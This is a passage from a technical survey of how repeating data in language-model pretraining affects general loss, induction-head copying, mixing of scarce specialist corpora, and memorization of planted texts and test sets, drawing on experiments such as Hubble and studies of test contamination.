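### Damage to copying

Repetition damaged the model's ability to copy from earlier in the same text more than it damaged prediction in general. Much of this ability seems to depend on induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. Suppose a document mentions the port of Orlund, which the model processes as two tokens, "Or" and "lund". When "Or" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Or" and makes "lund" more probable.

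Two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds information about the previous token to each token. The second uses that information to find the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and copies it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including names that never appeared in training, so it is a form of generalization rather than a memorized phrase. Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence in small attention-only models, where disabling the heads greatly reduces the model's ability to learn from earlier text. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the mechanism gets more complex in larger models but follows the same principle.

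Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. With a repeated share of only 3%, at the worst repeat count, models did as badly on this test as clean models a third of their size. On ordinary held-out text, the effective size of the same models fell by at most the factor of 1.15 shown in the table. The researchers also measured how strongly the attention heads picked out the token that an induction head should pick. On this measure, the models were on average equivalent to clean models about two-thirds their size.

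The effect is visible in predictions of individual words. A one-layer model trained without repeats gave more than 97% probability to "ters" after "Pot" on each of the last three mentions of the Potters, while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4%. One-layer models can't have induction heads, so the repeats damaged a simpler form of copying here. In a two-layer model, which can have induction heads, training with repeats lowered the probability of completing "Dursley" correctly on its second mention from 92% to 10%.

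The link to induction heads is plausible but not proven. When the team examined a two-layer model, they couldn't determine whether its induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it. Repetition also doesn't always harm this kind of mechanism. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) found that repetition helped small models learn sooner to attend to the few tokens that matter, a skill that induction heads rely on. The advantage was temporary, and in realistic models repetition carried a risk of overfitting.

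Repeating a random subset can even make learning possible. In one experiment in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), models learned modular multiplication (multiplication that keeps only the remainder after a division) from a total of 600 million training examples, counting repeats. Models that saw 600 million different examples once each failed to learn the task. Others saw 25 million examples 18 times each and another 150 million once, and reached 92% accuracy. Unlike web text, however, this task has one exact rule to find.

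Later training can undo much of the damage. Hernandez and colleagues took the models pretrained on 90% repeated data, which had shown the 73-fold reduction in effective size, and fine-tuned them on Python code. The models soon forgot the repeated text. They still performed worse than models trained on Python from scratch, by an amount equivalent to a 1.6-fold reduction in size.

### The experiment with compute-optimal budgets

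All the models in the 2022 experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had tens of thousands of tokens per parameter and the 800-million-parameter model had 125. Chudnovsky and colleagues ran the experiment again in 2026 with token budgets proportional to model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on filtered educational web text. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and they also tried budgets from a quarter to four times that size, though not for the largest models. As before, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool. The pool was repeated up to 20,000 times.

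Held-out loss again peaked at a middle repeat count. The count at which it peaked fell as models grew, approximately according to

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. Since the exponent is close to −1, a model with twice as many parameters reaches its peak at about half as many repeats. The length of training made little difference to the worst count.

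At the standard budget, the 344-million-parameter model trains on 6.88 billion tokens, of which 688 million are repeated. Its loss peaked at about 155 repeats, and 688 million divided by 155 gives a pool of about 4.5 million tokens. The smallest and largest models compare as follows:

| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 680 million | 6.88 billion |
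| Repeated tokens | 68 million | 688 million |
| Worst repeat count | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Pool size at that count | about 50,000 tokens | about 4.5 million tokens |
| Compute-equivalent loss | 19% | 33% |

The last row is the team's measure of damage. They fitted a curve to the clean runs that gives the loss for any amount of computation. For each run with repeats, they then read off how much computation a clean run would need to reach the same loss:

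compute-equivalent loss = 1 − (computation a clean run would need ÷ computation actually used)

For the largest model, a run without repeats would need only 67% of the computation to reach the same loss, so the repeats wasted a third of the computation although they took up only a tenth of it. The rise in loss is small, from about 2.93 to about 3.01 on the fitted curve, or 2.6%, but the curve is so flat that making up the difference takes a lot of computation.

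The two experiments agree fairly well on where the peak is. For a model with 800 million parameters, the 2026 formula gives about 66 repeats, while Hernandez and colleagues found about 100 using roughly six times as many tokens per parameter. This is further evidence that the worst number of repeats depends much more on model size than on the length of training.

### The same peak in linear regression

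Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the peak in a version of linear regression, which has no attention, layers or language. In their setup, the right answer depends on many features of each example, but the learner has access to only some of them. The visible features in a training set will be slightly correlated with the hidden ones by chance, and the regression fits these coincidences as if they were real patterns. The coincidences mostly cancel out over many independent examples, but copies of a single example all contain the same one, so repetition reinforces it.

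With r copies of each repeated example, the expected error on new data is

test error = h × [1 + tr(M⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) M⁻¹)], where M = C_u + rC_d

Here h is the error that would remain even with a perfect fit, because of the hidden features. The matrices C_u and C_d summarize the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Copies differ from new examples because of the r². The copies get r times the weight in the fit, but their shared coincidence contributes r² to the variance, whereas r independent examples would contribute only r.

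Take 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples, and 1,000 further places in the training set for a repeated pool to fill. The formula then gives roughly these results:

| Examples in the pool | Copies of each | Error added, as a fraction of h |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.019 |

The damage is greatest when the repeated pool is of intermediate size. A single example can distort the fit in only one direction out of 100, however often it appears. A hundred examples can distort it in many directions, but with ten copies each, they have much less weight against the unique data. In the team's simulations, the damage peaked at larger pools for learners with more visible features, which matches the trend in the language models.

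In this example, the worst pool has only a tenth as many examples as there are visible features, so a pool can do serious damage without filling the learner's capacity. This may help explain the puzzle about capacity, which is even greater in the 2026 experiment. Memorizing 4.5 million tokens would take only about 1.5% of the 344-million-parameter model's capacity, by the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. But Chudnovsky and colleagues present the regression as a toy model, and it can't show what happens inside a language model.

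### How far the result reaches

The peak seems real, since two teams found it with different models and corpora, but its height and exact position are less certain. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so they can't say how much of any difference is chance. Across their sweeps, the highest loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above the clean baseline. The peaks were often broad, and in some sweeps the loss came down only slightly at very high repeat counts. The typical peak was just 1.8% above the higher end of its curve. These effects are more modest than the word "destroys" in the paper's title suggests. The team treats its percentages of wasted computation as point estimates, and these depend on a curve with three constants fitted to only six clean runs.

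Extrapolating the formula to large models is risky. At about 62 billion parameters, the formula gives a worst repeat count of one, which means no repetition at all, and for larger models it gives impossible values. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and don't offer the formula as an exact prediction for very large models. Hernandez and colleagues similarly extrapolated that just two repeats would significantly damage models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That extrapolation was for models still trained on only 100 billion tokens, and they expected the real damage to be milder.

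Even the exponent depends on what counts as a parameter. The formula includes the input and output embeddings, which make up 85% of the smallest model's parameters but only half of the largest model's. Without them, the smallest and largest models imply an exponent of about −0.62 instead of −0.96. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the published formula puts the peak at about 8 repeats and the alternative at about 15.

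Experiments at low repeat counts give little sign that the peak in damage moves to fewer repeats as models grow. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* kept the share of mathematical text fixed and used either unique text or a smaller amount repeated two or four times. Loss on scientific papers and news stayed nearly the same. In Chai and Xiong's runs, where half of the tokens came from text repeated eight times, the damage shrank as models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. According to the formula, the peak should have moved down over this range from several hundred repeats to about 44, much closer to eight, so one might have expected the damage at eight repeats to grow.

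Chai and Xiong confirm that concentrating repetition in less text raises loss more, even at low repeat counts. They compared taking half of the training budget from text seen twice with taking a third of it from text seen four times. Both setups had the same total amounts of distinct text and repetition. Loss in the more concentrated setup was only 0.004 bits per byte higher on average, but it was higher in all 18 paired comparisons.

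Both main experiments also chose their repeated text at random, and neither tested strong regularization, which reduces the harm from repeating a whole corpus. Developers who repeat text on purpose choose text they want the model to learn from. Repeating chosen text could well have similar side effects on other text, as Hernandez and colleagues expect, but loss on general text doesn't measure what the model gains from the chosen documents.

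### What this means for a corpus of a few million tokens

Suppose a developer has 5 million tokens of text that they value highly, and they train a 344-million-parameter model on 6.88 billion tokens. If the valued text makes up 10% of the training tokens, the model sees each document in it about 138 times. That number of repetitions is almost exactly the worst case, and it would waste around a third of the computation.

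For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the same 10% share means 2,800 repeats. That is far beyond the point where damage to general ability likely peaks, so the damage may be smaller. It probably wouldn't vanish, since the billion-parameter model in the 2022 experiment still performed like a model 0.8 times its size after 1,220 repeats. The developer would also be using a tenth of the training tokens on text that the model had probably memorized long before training ended, so the last thousand repeats would be hard to justify.

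A much smaller share looks far safer. The arithmetic behind memorization suggests a rough limit on the damage. If the average training loss ends up no higher than it would have been on clean text, then the loss on the fresh part can rise by at most

largest proportional rise = share ÷ (1 − share)

This limit is 11% for a 10% share, 1% for a 1% share and 0.1% for a 0.1% share. Real training could exceed it, because training isn't guaranteed to find such a good average. But the largest rise that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured at a 10% share was 4.2%, well below the limit.

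Measurements at low repeat counts also favor small shares. Chai and Xiong varied both the repeated share and the repeat count, up to 32 repeats, in models with 45 million parameters. For a corpus of fixed size, halving its share also halves its repeat count, and their fitted formula then implies about 4.5 times less extra loss. In a separate set of runs, they estimated how many repeats a 59-million-parameter model can take before its loss rises by 0.01 bits per byte, which is a little under 1%:

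tolerable repeat count = 2.7 × share^(−0.87)

For a run of 2 billion tokens, a 5-million-token corpus reaches this limit at a share of about 7%, or 28 repeats.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, the developer could give each document the same 28 exposures using a share of only 0.1%. The rough limit would allow a rise in loss of about 0.1%, too small to matter for most purposes. Wei and colleagues found no general harm in the *Hubble* experiments, where planted texts made up less than 0.1% of the tokens, even though the models had seen some of those texts many times.

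## Repeating a scarce specialist corpus alongside fresh text

A developer who wants a model to work well in Swahili or organic chemistry usually has a small specialist corpus and almost unlimited general web text. The natural plan is to mix the two, repeating the specialist corpus many times while the general text stays fresh. The loss on new Swahili or chemistry text, which matters most to this developer, can keep falling for many more passes than one might expect from the experiments on general text.

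### Loss on the target falls, then rises

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports more than 2,000 training runs of this kind, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main series, the researchers mixed general English text with a target corpus of German web text, which they cut to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They varied the German share and trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter. They also ran versions with French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

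When the German corpus was small and its share high, the loss on held-out German text fell and then rose sharply. The turning point depended on how many times the model had gone through the corpus, so the same share could be harmless with 500 million German tokens and harmful with 50 million. As a check, the researchers trained models with 60 billion German tokens available, enough to avoid any repetition, and found that a higher German share always gave a lower German loss. The rise in loss therefore came from repetition, not from the amount of German.

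The best repeat count grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. For the corpus of 50 million tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. At 100 training tokens per parameter, these shares imply almost the same count:

- 101 million parameters: 9.5% × 10.1 billion ÷ 50 million ≈ 19 repeats
- 539 million parameters: 1.9% × 53.9 billion ÷ 50 million ≈ 20 repeats

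Twenty repetitions was also about the most they tried for the larger model on this corpus, so its best count could be higher. In runs three times as long relative to model size, with two scarce corpora at once, the best count for the smallest corpora reached about 30. The exact count matters little, since a wide range of counts came close to the lowest loss.

At a fixed German share, larger models started to overfit after fewer training tokens, but they had reached a lower German loss by then. A small corpus is therefore no reason to prefer a small model.

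### How much the fresh text helps

The researchers attribute this to general text acting as a regularizer. The model has to keep predicting new English pages, which limits how closely its parameters can fit the repeated German ones.

Their contrast between 15 to 20 repeats and the four-epoch rule exaggerates the difference, because four epochs is roughly how long repeated text stays almost as good as fresh text, whereas 15 to 20 is where the loss stops falling. A fairer comparison is with the number of epochs at which loss is lowest for a model trained on a repeated corpus alone, with the same amount of unique text per parameter. The 101-million-parameter model had about 0.5 unique German tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model, trained only on repeats of a billion tokens, had the same ratio, and its loss was lowest after 3.6 epochs. Fresh text thus seems to allow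 about five times as many repeats before the loss stops falling, although the two training recipes differed.

In another experiment, repeating a specialist corpus 33 times mixed with web text apparently did less harm than repeating it a few times alone. Researchers pretrained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 5% of them from a 300-million-token corpus that was mostly music in text notation, so the model went through the corpus about 33 times. They then fine-tuned this model on the music alone, and did the same with a model that had never trained on the corpus. Fine-tuning typically began to overfit after about five passes, but the model that had already trained on the music overfitted less than the one that was new to it.

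### Scaling laws for mixtures

To predict the best share without a full set of trials, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* extends the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to two sources:

effective data = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

target loss = E + A/(effective data)^α + γ × h

Here h is the target corpus's share of training, D is the total number of training tokens, U is the number of unique target tokens, and r is the repeat count. The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose value, τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one, and γ is a penalty on high shares. General tokens count in full however long training lasts, while the contribution of the target corpus levels off.

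The researchers tested the law by calculating how much training a developer would waste by using the share it predicts to be best instead of the actual best share. The median waste was 26% of the training tokens, compared with 88% for a law that treats repeated tokens as fresh. Predictions were less reliable for a model larger than any used in the fit, with 58% wasted on German and 24% on mathematics.

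The law can pick a share for a given amount of training, but it can't describe the upturn in loss. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) points out that effective data at a fixed share always increases with further repeats, so the predicted loss can only fall. The law also treats general text as more data, not as something that restrains overfitting, so its good predictions are only weak evidence for the regularizer explanation.

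The music experiments led to a formula that does allow an upturn. It splits the target loss into the loss on the training copies, which keeps falling, and the gap between training and held-out text, which keeps growing:

target loss = (C + A × T^(−a)) + B × T^b

T is the number of training tokens, and most of the constants depend on the music's share. The formula, fitted to runs with shares up to 5%, correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes through the music.

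### The best count at different model sizes

Wang and Kanamori kept the target corpus at 100 million tokens and its share at 80%, and trained a separate model to completion for each repeat count. A higher count therefore also meant longer training and more general text. On biomedical papers, the best count fell steadily as models grew:

| Parameters | Best of the seven counts tested |
|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 (the highest tested) |
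| 50 million | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 |
| 200 million | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 |

A simple formula describes the trend:

target loss = A_N + B/√r + P × N × r

The second term is the benefit of further training, and the third is the harm from repetition, which grows with model size N. The loss is lowest at r = (B/(2PN))^(2/3), so a model eight times as large should need a quarter as many repeats. Wang and Kanamori used models of up to 80 million parameters to predict the best counts at 200 million, before training any models of that size. They predicted 9.7 repeats for the biomedical papers and 11.4 for court decisions, and the best measured counts were 11 and 12. Predictions for still larger models were less accurate. For a mathematical corpus at 520 million parameters, the formula gave 4 repeats, but 8 worked better.

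In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline. They mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text and trained every model on about 3.7 billion tokens in total. The best repetition count was about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 5 for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* reports the opposite trend, with the best number of repetitions rising slightly as models grow. But in that study, the target corpus and the total amount of training grew in proportion to the model, so larger models didn't have less text per parameter. The experiments on whole corpora show the same pattern.

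Most developers are in between, because their specialist corpus stays the same size while the general text grows with the model. In the German runs, which match this situation most closely, the best repetition count was about 20 at both 101 million and 539 million parameters. More general text may offset the effect of a larger model, but two sizes, one of them at the edge of the tested range, are weak evidence for a rule.

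The best number of repeats also differs between studies. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* puts it at only 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Its models were trained on at least 2.5 unique target tokens per parameter, several times more than in the German runs with the smallest corpus, which should have made repetition safer. The kind of text and the training recipe probably both matter. In the same study, models tolerated more repeats when the learning rate stayed high for longer.

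Developers therefore need to run their own trials, but short trials can mislead badly. Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.17-billion-parameter model for a sixteenth of the full length, and the best share of Wikipedia text appeared to be 100%, because even then the model went through it only twice. At full length, the best share was 15%. When they also cut the Wikipedia corpus to a sixteenth, so that the repeat counts matched, the trial's best share was within ten percentage points of the full-length result. This method failed for the 30-million-parameter model, probably because the reduced corpus was too small to learn from.

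The similarity between the general text and the target corpus seems to matter less for the best number of repetitions. Wang and Kanamori paired a Wikipedia corpus with twelve versions of the general text, some closer to the corpus in meaning and others using the same names for people and places. With every version, the best number of repetitions was 48 at 35 million parameters and 32 at 50 million. But general text made up only a fifth of training, and the repetition counts they tested were far apart, so they could have missed a modest effect.

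### Relaxing the filter instead of repeating

A developer who selects a target corpus by quality can loosen the filter to get more text instead of repeating the best of it. The mixture study tested this with a 101-million-parameter model. After 30 billion training tokens, training on text between the 90th and 99th percentiles of quality gave a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. When the researchers cut the selections to equal size, the top 1% gave better results.

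The comparison puts the top 1% at a disadvantage because it held only 26 million tokens. At 10%, the lowest share tested, the model repeats those tokens about 115 times over 30 billion tokens of training. A 2% share would have meant about 23 passes, close to the best counts in the German experiments, and might have narrowed the gap considerably. The result supports relaxing the filter rather than repeating a tiny corpus a hundred times, but it doesn't show how relaxing the filter compares with moderate repetition.

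### Introducing the corpus early or late

Many developers keep their specialist text for the end, pretraining on general text and then fine-tuning on the target. The music experiments tested whether it helps to add the same text to pretraining as well. The researchers used corpora of 300 million, 30 million and 3 million tokens, fine-tuned every model on the target afterwards, and stopped when its held-out loss was lowest. Their shares imply very different repeat counts:

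| Target's share of pretraining | 300 million tokens | 30 million tokens | 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 200 billion | 0.7 | 7 | 67 |
| 1% of 200 billion | 7 | 67 | 667 |
| 2% of 200 billion | 13 | 133 | 1,333 |
| 5% of 200 billion | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |
| 1% of the last 20 billion only | 0.7 | 7 | 67 |

With 300 million tokens, mixing from the start helped. The final loss on music was 2.0% lower than with fine-tuning alone, and the model could match the best result of ordinary pretraining with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. Loss fell by 1.5% on mathematical proofs and 0.8% on chemistry. Adding some general text to the fine-tuning stage also helped, but less than mixing the music in early.

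The best share of specialist text fell as training got longer. A 10% share was best below about 30 billion tokens, and 2% overtook 5% somewhere past 240 billion. At that point, training with a 5% share had made 40 passes over the specialist corpus, and training with a 2% share had made 16.

With the smaller corpora, early mixing helped in runs of 40 billion tokens but helped less, or did harm, in runs of 120 billion or more. The researchers then took a model trained on 180 billion general tokens and mixed in the target corpus only for the last 20 billion. For the 30-million-token corpus, this worked better than mixing in any share from the start. In the table, a 0.1% share throughout and a 1% share at the end both come to about seven passes, but the late passes were more useful, so seeing the text fewer times doesn't fully explain the advantage. A likely reason is that the model had less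 time to forget the text, but the experiment didn't test this.

The model overfitted to the 3-million-token corpus even when it trained on it only at the end. It still made 67 passes over the corpus, as many as with the lowest early share. A late share of 0.1% would have reduced this to about seven, but nobody tried it, so the best way to use a corpus this small is still unknown.

Early mixing also helped more when the target was unlike the general text. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the researchers varied the amount of ordinary Japanese in the pretraining data. Early mixing of translated sentence pairs reduced the final loss by about 2% when a tenth of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5% when almost none was.

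### Why the target can benefit while general text suffers

Repeating a scarce specialist corpus 20 or 30 times can be useful, even though Hernandez and colleagues found damage when a repeated pool took up 10% of training. They measured loss on general text, and their pool was a random slice of that same text, so repeating it had almost no benefit to offset the harm. A German corpus mixed into English text provides nearly everything the model learns about German, so repeating it can lower German loss even if it raises English loss.

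The two losses can also move the other way. When Wang and Kanamori doubled the repeats of a mathematical corpus from 16 to 32 for a 50-million-parameter model, its loss on mathematics rose by 0.19 and its loss on general text fell by 0.22. The run with 32 repeats also included twice as much general text.

For a small corpus, the share that is best for the target is often too low to do much harm elsewhere. The 539-million-parameter model did best with German at 1.9% of training. At 10%, it would have gone through the 50 million German tokens 108 times. That is far more than the best number for German, and close to the 80 to 100 repeats at which Chudnovsky and colleagues' formula predicts the most damage to general text for a model of this size. In the music experiments, likewise, shares of up to 5% barely changed the loss on general web text, but a 10% share, or about 67 passes, raised it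 noticeably.

Larger target corpora cause a different problem, because they displace general text even if the model repeats them little. The 101-million-parameter model averaged 43.7% on English benchmarks when it trained with the 50-million-token German corpus at its best share of the training data, and 39.7% with the billion-token corpus. The billion-token corpus had the fewest repeats but took up much more of training.

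### Using these results for a corpus meant to shape behaviour

A developer might want to change how a model acts by training it on a small corpus, such as stories about AI systems that admit their mistakes. The corpus's share of the training data and its number of repeats are calculated the same way as for a specialist corpus, but the repeat counts that work best for a specialist corpus don't carry over.

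All these studies chose the best number of passes by loss on held-out text of the same kind, and none measured dispositions. For the stories, the equivalent measure would be loss on a new story about an AI system admitting a mistake. The model's tendency to admit its own mistakes might level off after two passes, or keep growing long after that loss had started to rise. A very small corpus would also be outside the tested range. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 5 million tokens is 0.0007 unique tokens per parameter, while the smallest ratio in the mixture experiments was about 0.012.

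English web pages teach a model little about German, so adding them to a German corpus mainly limits overfitting. But general web text also contains many stories about AI systems, including some that hide their mistakes. If the specialist corpus is meant to teach a model how to behave, adding more general text could weaken the intended behaviour as well as reduce overfitting.

The results on timing are only suggestive. They favour introducing a corpus of 30 million tokens late, and early mixing helped less when the text resembled the rest of the training data, as English stories would. But every model in those experiments was later fine-tuned on the same target text. A model trained on stories about AI behaviour usually goes through post-training on quite different data, which could strengthen or erase what it learned. Researchers have directly tested how inserting such documents late in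 training affects behaviour.

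## Texts planted at known repeat counts

The best evidence of what a model remembers from repeated documents comes from texts that researchers planted in the training data. Held-out loss reveals little about this.

### The early extraction studies

The first studies relied on copies already present in web text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times in C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed many duplicates. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and had it generate text without a prompt. Between 1.5% and 2% of the tokens it generated were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. When they removed the duplicates and trained again, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.3%.

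*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models spontaneously reproduced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Those figures imply that the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies should raise the rate about eightfold. But doubling the number of epochs, which also doubles the exposures, only tripled it. This may be because extra epochs leave a passage's share of training unchanged. The study also couldn't rule out another explanation, that much-copied texts are easier to learn anyway.

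In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a passage extractable if a model that always chooses the most probable next token reproduces it exactly when given the tokens that precede it in the training data. They prompted the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, to produce the last 50 tokens of each text in a sample weighted toward long and heavily duplicated texts.

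The extractable fraction rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the texts after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. To estimate how many texts a model could complete without having memorized them, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other data. These models completed about 6% of the texts, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

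In 2022, researchers therefore thought that models rarely recite text with only a few copies in the training data, and that removing duplicates prevents most but not all recitation. These three studies did not set the number of copies themselves, so it was harder to tell how many copies lead a model to recite a text. Some earlier researchers had planted artificial strings in training text to test for memorization, but *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that most studies still either use the duplicates already in a corpus or try only a few repeat counts.

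### How Hubble plants its texts

Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to measure the effect of copies directly. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with planted additions:

- 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, and single sentences that each have a known paraphrase
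- biographies of invented people, excerpts from European court records, and chat logs
- questions from standard tests, with the answers

The team randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, although the smaller collections used fewer levels. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Planted texts average about 100 tokens, so even 256 copies of one text make up only about one in four million tokens of the smaller corpus. To keep the counts accurate, the team removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts.

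Because the draw was random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error comes from the number of copies. In the clearest case, the team took pairs of paraphrases, planted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, and later checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The models began to favour the planted wording at about four copies.

The method assumes that copies of one text don't affect the score on another. That assumption failed for ELLie, a test about sentences with omitted words. Many of its items share a first sentence, so an item that was never planted could closely resemble one planted 16 times. Models without planted text scored close to zero on this test, while those with planted text got more than half of the never-planted items right. To check the assumption for the collection as a whole, the team trained three more models, each with only one of the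 three groups of texts. Their results matched those of the models trained on all three.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar design with finer steps between repeat counts, in which 3-billion-parameter models train on book excerpts 1 to 128 times. But the excerpts make up about 5% of training, enough that the repetition itself could affect the models' general ability.

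### How many copies it takes

Each invented biography gives a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and identification number. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus recovered nearly every detail, as long as the prompt contained either the rest of the biography or all of the text before the missing detail.

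With only the person's name, it did far worse. It could write out the identification number after the full preceding text, but after the name alone it continued with a generic statement. (At high repeat counts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies did better from the name alone.)

The chat logs show a similar limit. Each log came from a person playing a character, but the team left the character's description out of the training data. Given a username, the models did barely better than chance at picking the right description out of ten. When the training data contained 64 copies of a log, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username for a description 34% of the time.

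The number of copies needed also depends on the test. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the same 8-billion-parameter model already had a clearly lower loss on it than on unplanted passages. It did not become measurably better at reproducing the next 100 tokens exactly until there were 16 copies. This gap is expected, because an exact match requires every token to be right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, its chance of producing 100 in a row by random sampling is 0.003%. At 99% per token, the chance is 37%.

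Loss can also help someone guess whether a text was in the training data. The scores below, for models trained on the larger corpus, are the probability that a planted text has a lower loss than an unplanted text of the same kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Passages from obscure books, 1 billion parameters | The same, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion parameters | The same, 8 billion |
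|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model reaches roughly the same score with a quarter of the copies. A single copy has hardly any effect on the score, and chance differences between the groups are almost as large as that effect. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on no planted text scored 0.52 on the same one-copy book passages.

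A book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how easily the smaller models memorized its passages, and only a slight difference for the larger models. Wei and colleagues had expected the models to memorize passages from popular books more easily because other web pages discuss those books.

### Test questions in the training data

Planting test questions lets the team compare memorization with generalization by scoring a model both on questions it trained on and on others from the same test. A single copy of each question was enough to raise the scores of models trained on the smaller corpus on planted questions from tests of general facts, everyday physical reasoning and sentence completion. On unplanted questions from the same tests, these models mostly did no better than models trained without any planted text, and in a few cases they did worse. The exceptions were small gains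 on the test of facts and in some settings of the sentence-completion test.

Part of the reason is that learning one answer helps little with the next. Learning where one politician was born, for example, doesn't tell a model where another was. Questions on the same test share a format and perhaps a skill, but a model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text has practised that skill far more on the web text than on a few thousand short questions. The quickest way to lower the loss on a planted question is to store its answer. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that a handful of test questions in pretraining is too few to teach the task.

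Memorized answers can even mislead. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. Here is an invented pair:

- Maya lent Ines an umbrella because ___ had forgotten hers. (Ines)
- Maya lent Ines an umbrella because ___ had brought two. (Maya)

The team planted only one sentence from each pair. The models did worse on the other sentence than on pairs they had never seen, presumably because the familiar opening led them to recall the memorized name. When the team planted questions in multiple-choice format but tested them as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

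An experiment in *Memory Dial* (2026) artificially strengthened memorization during training and found a similar split. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points on Turkish reasoning questions the model had seen and by 0.8 points on those it hadn't.

The ELLie items and the biographies are exceptions. On ELLie, unplanted items benefited because they shared sentences with planted ones. The models also had a lower loss on unplanted biographies than models trained without planted text, because all the biographies follow one template. The benefit to unseen texts came from what they had in common with the planted ones, which for most test questions was very little.

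### When one copy of a whole test matters

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted an entire test, MATH, and required models to write out full answers. MATH contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with up to 3,162 copies of the test mixed into filtered web text.

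The number of correct answers hardly changed up to 10 copies, rose sharply at around 100, and approached 100% at the highest counts. The loss on the solutions reacted much earlier. For each number of copies, the team fitted the curve

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without contamination, E came out at 3.594. With one copy of the test in the corpus, almost all the models had a loss below that. Taken literally, a single copy was worth more than an infinite amount of extra training on clean text.

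There are good reasons not to take it literally. A loss of 3.594 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of less than 3%, and it is hard to believe that training on clean text could never do better. The figure is extrapolated from a few small models. One copy also makes up 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest's, a far greater share than any single text has in the Hubble experiments.

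Some of the drop in loss may also come from learning how mathematical solutions are written, since they look quite different from ordinary web pages. Fine-tuning the uncontaminated models on a separate set of MATH problems also lowered their loss on the test, which supports this explanation. Separating this effect from memorization of the test would have required leaving part of the test out of training, as in Hubble.

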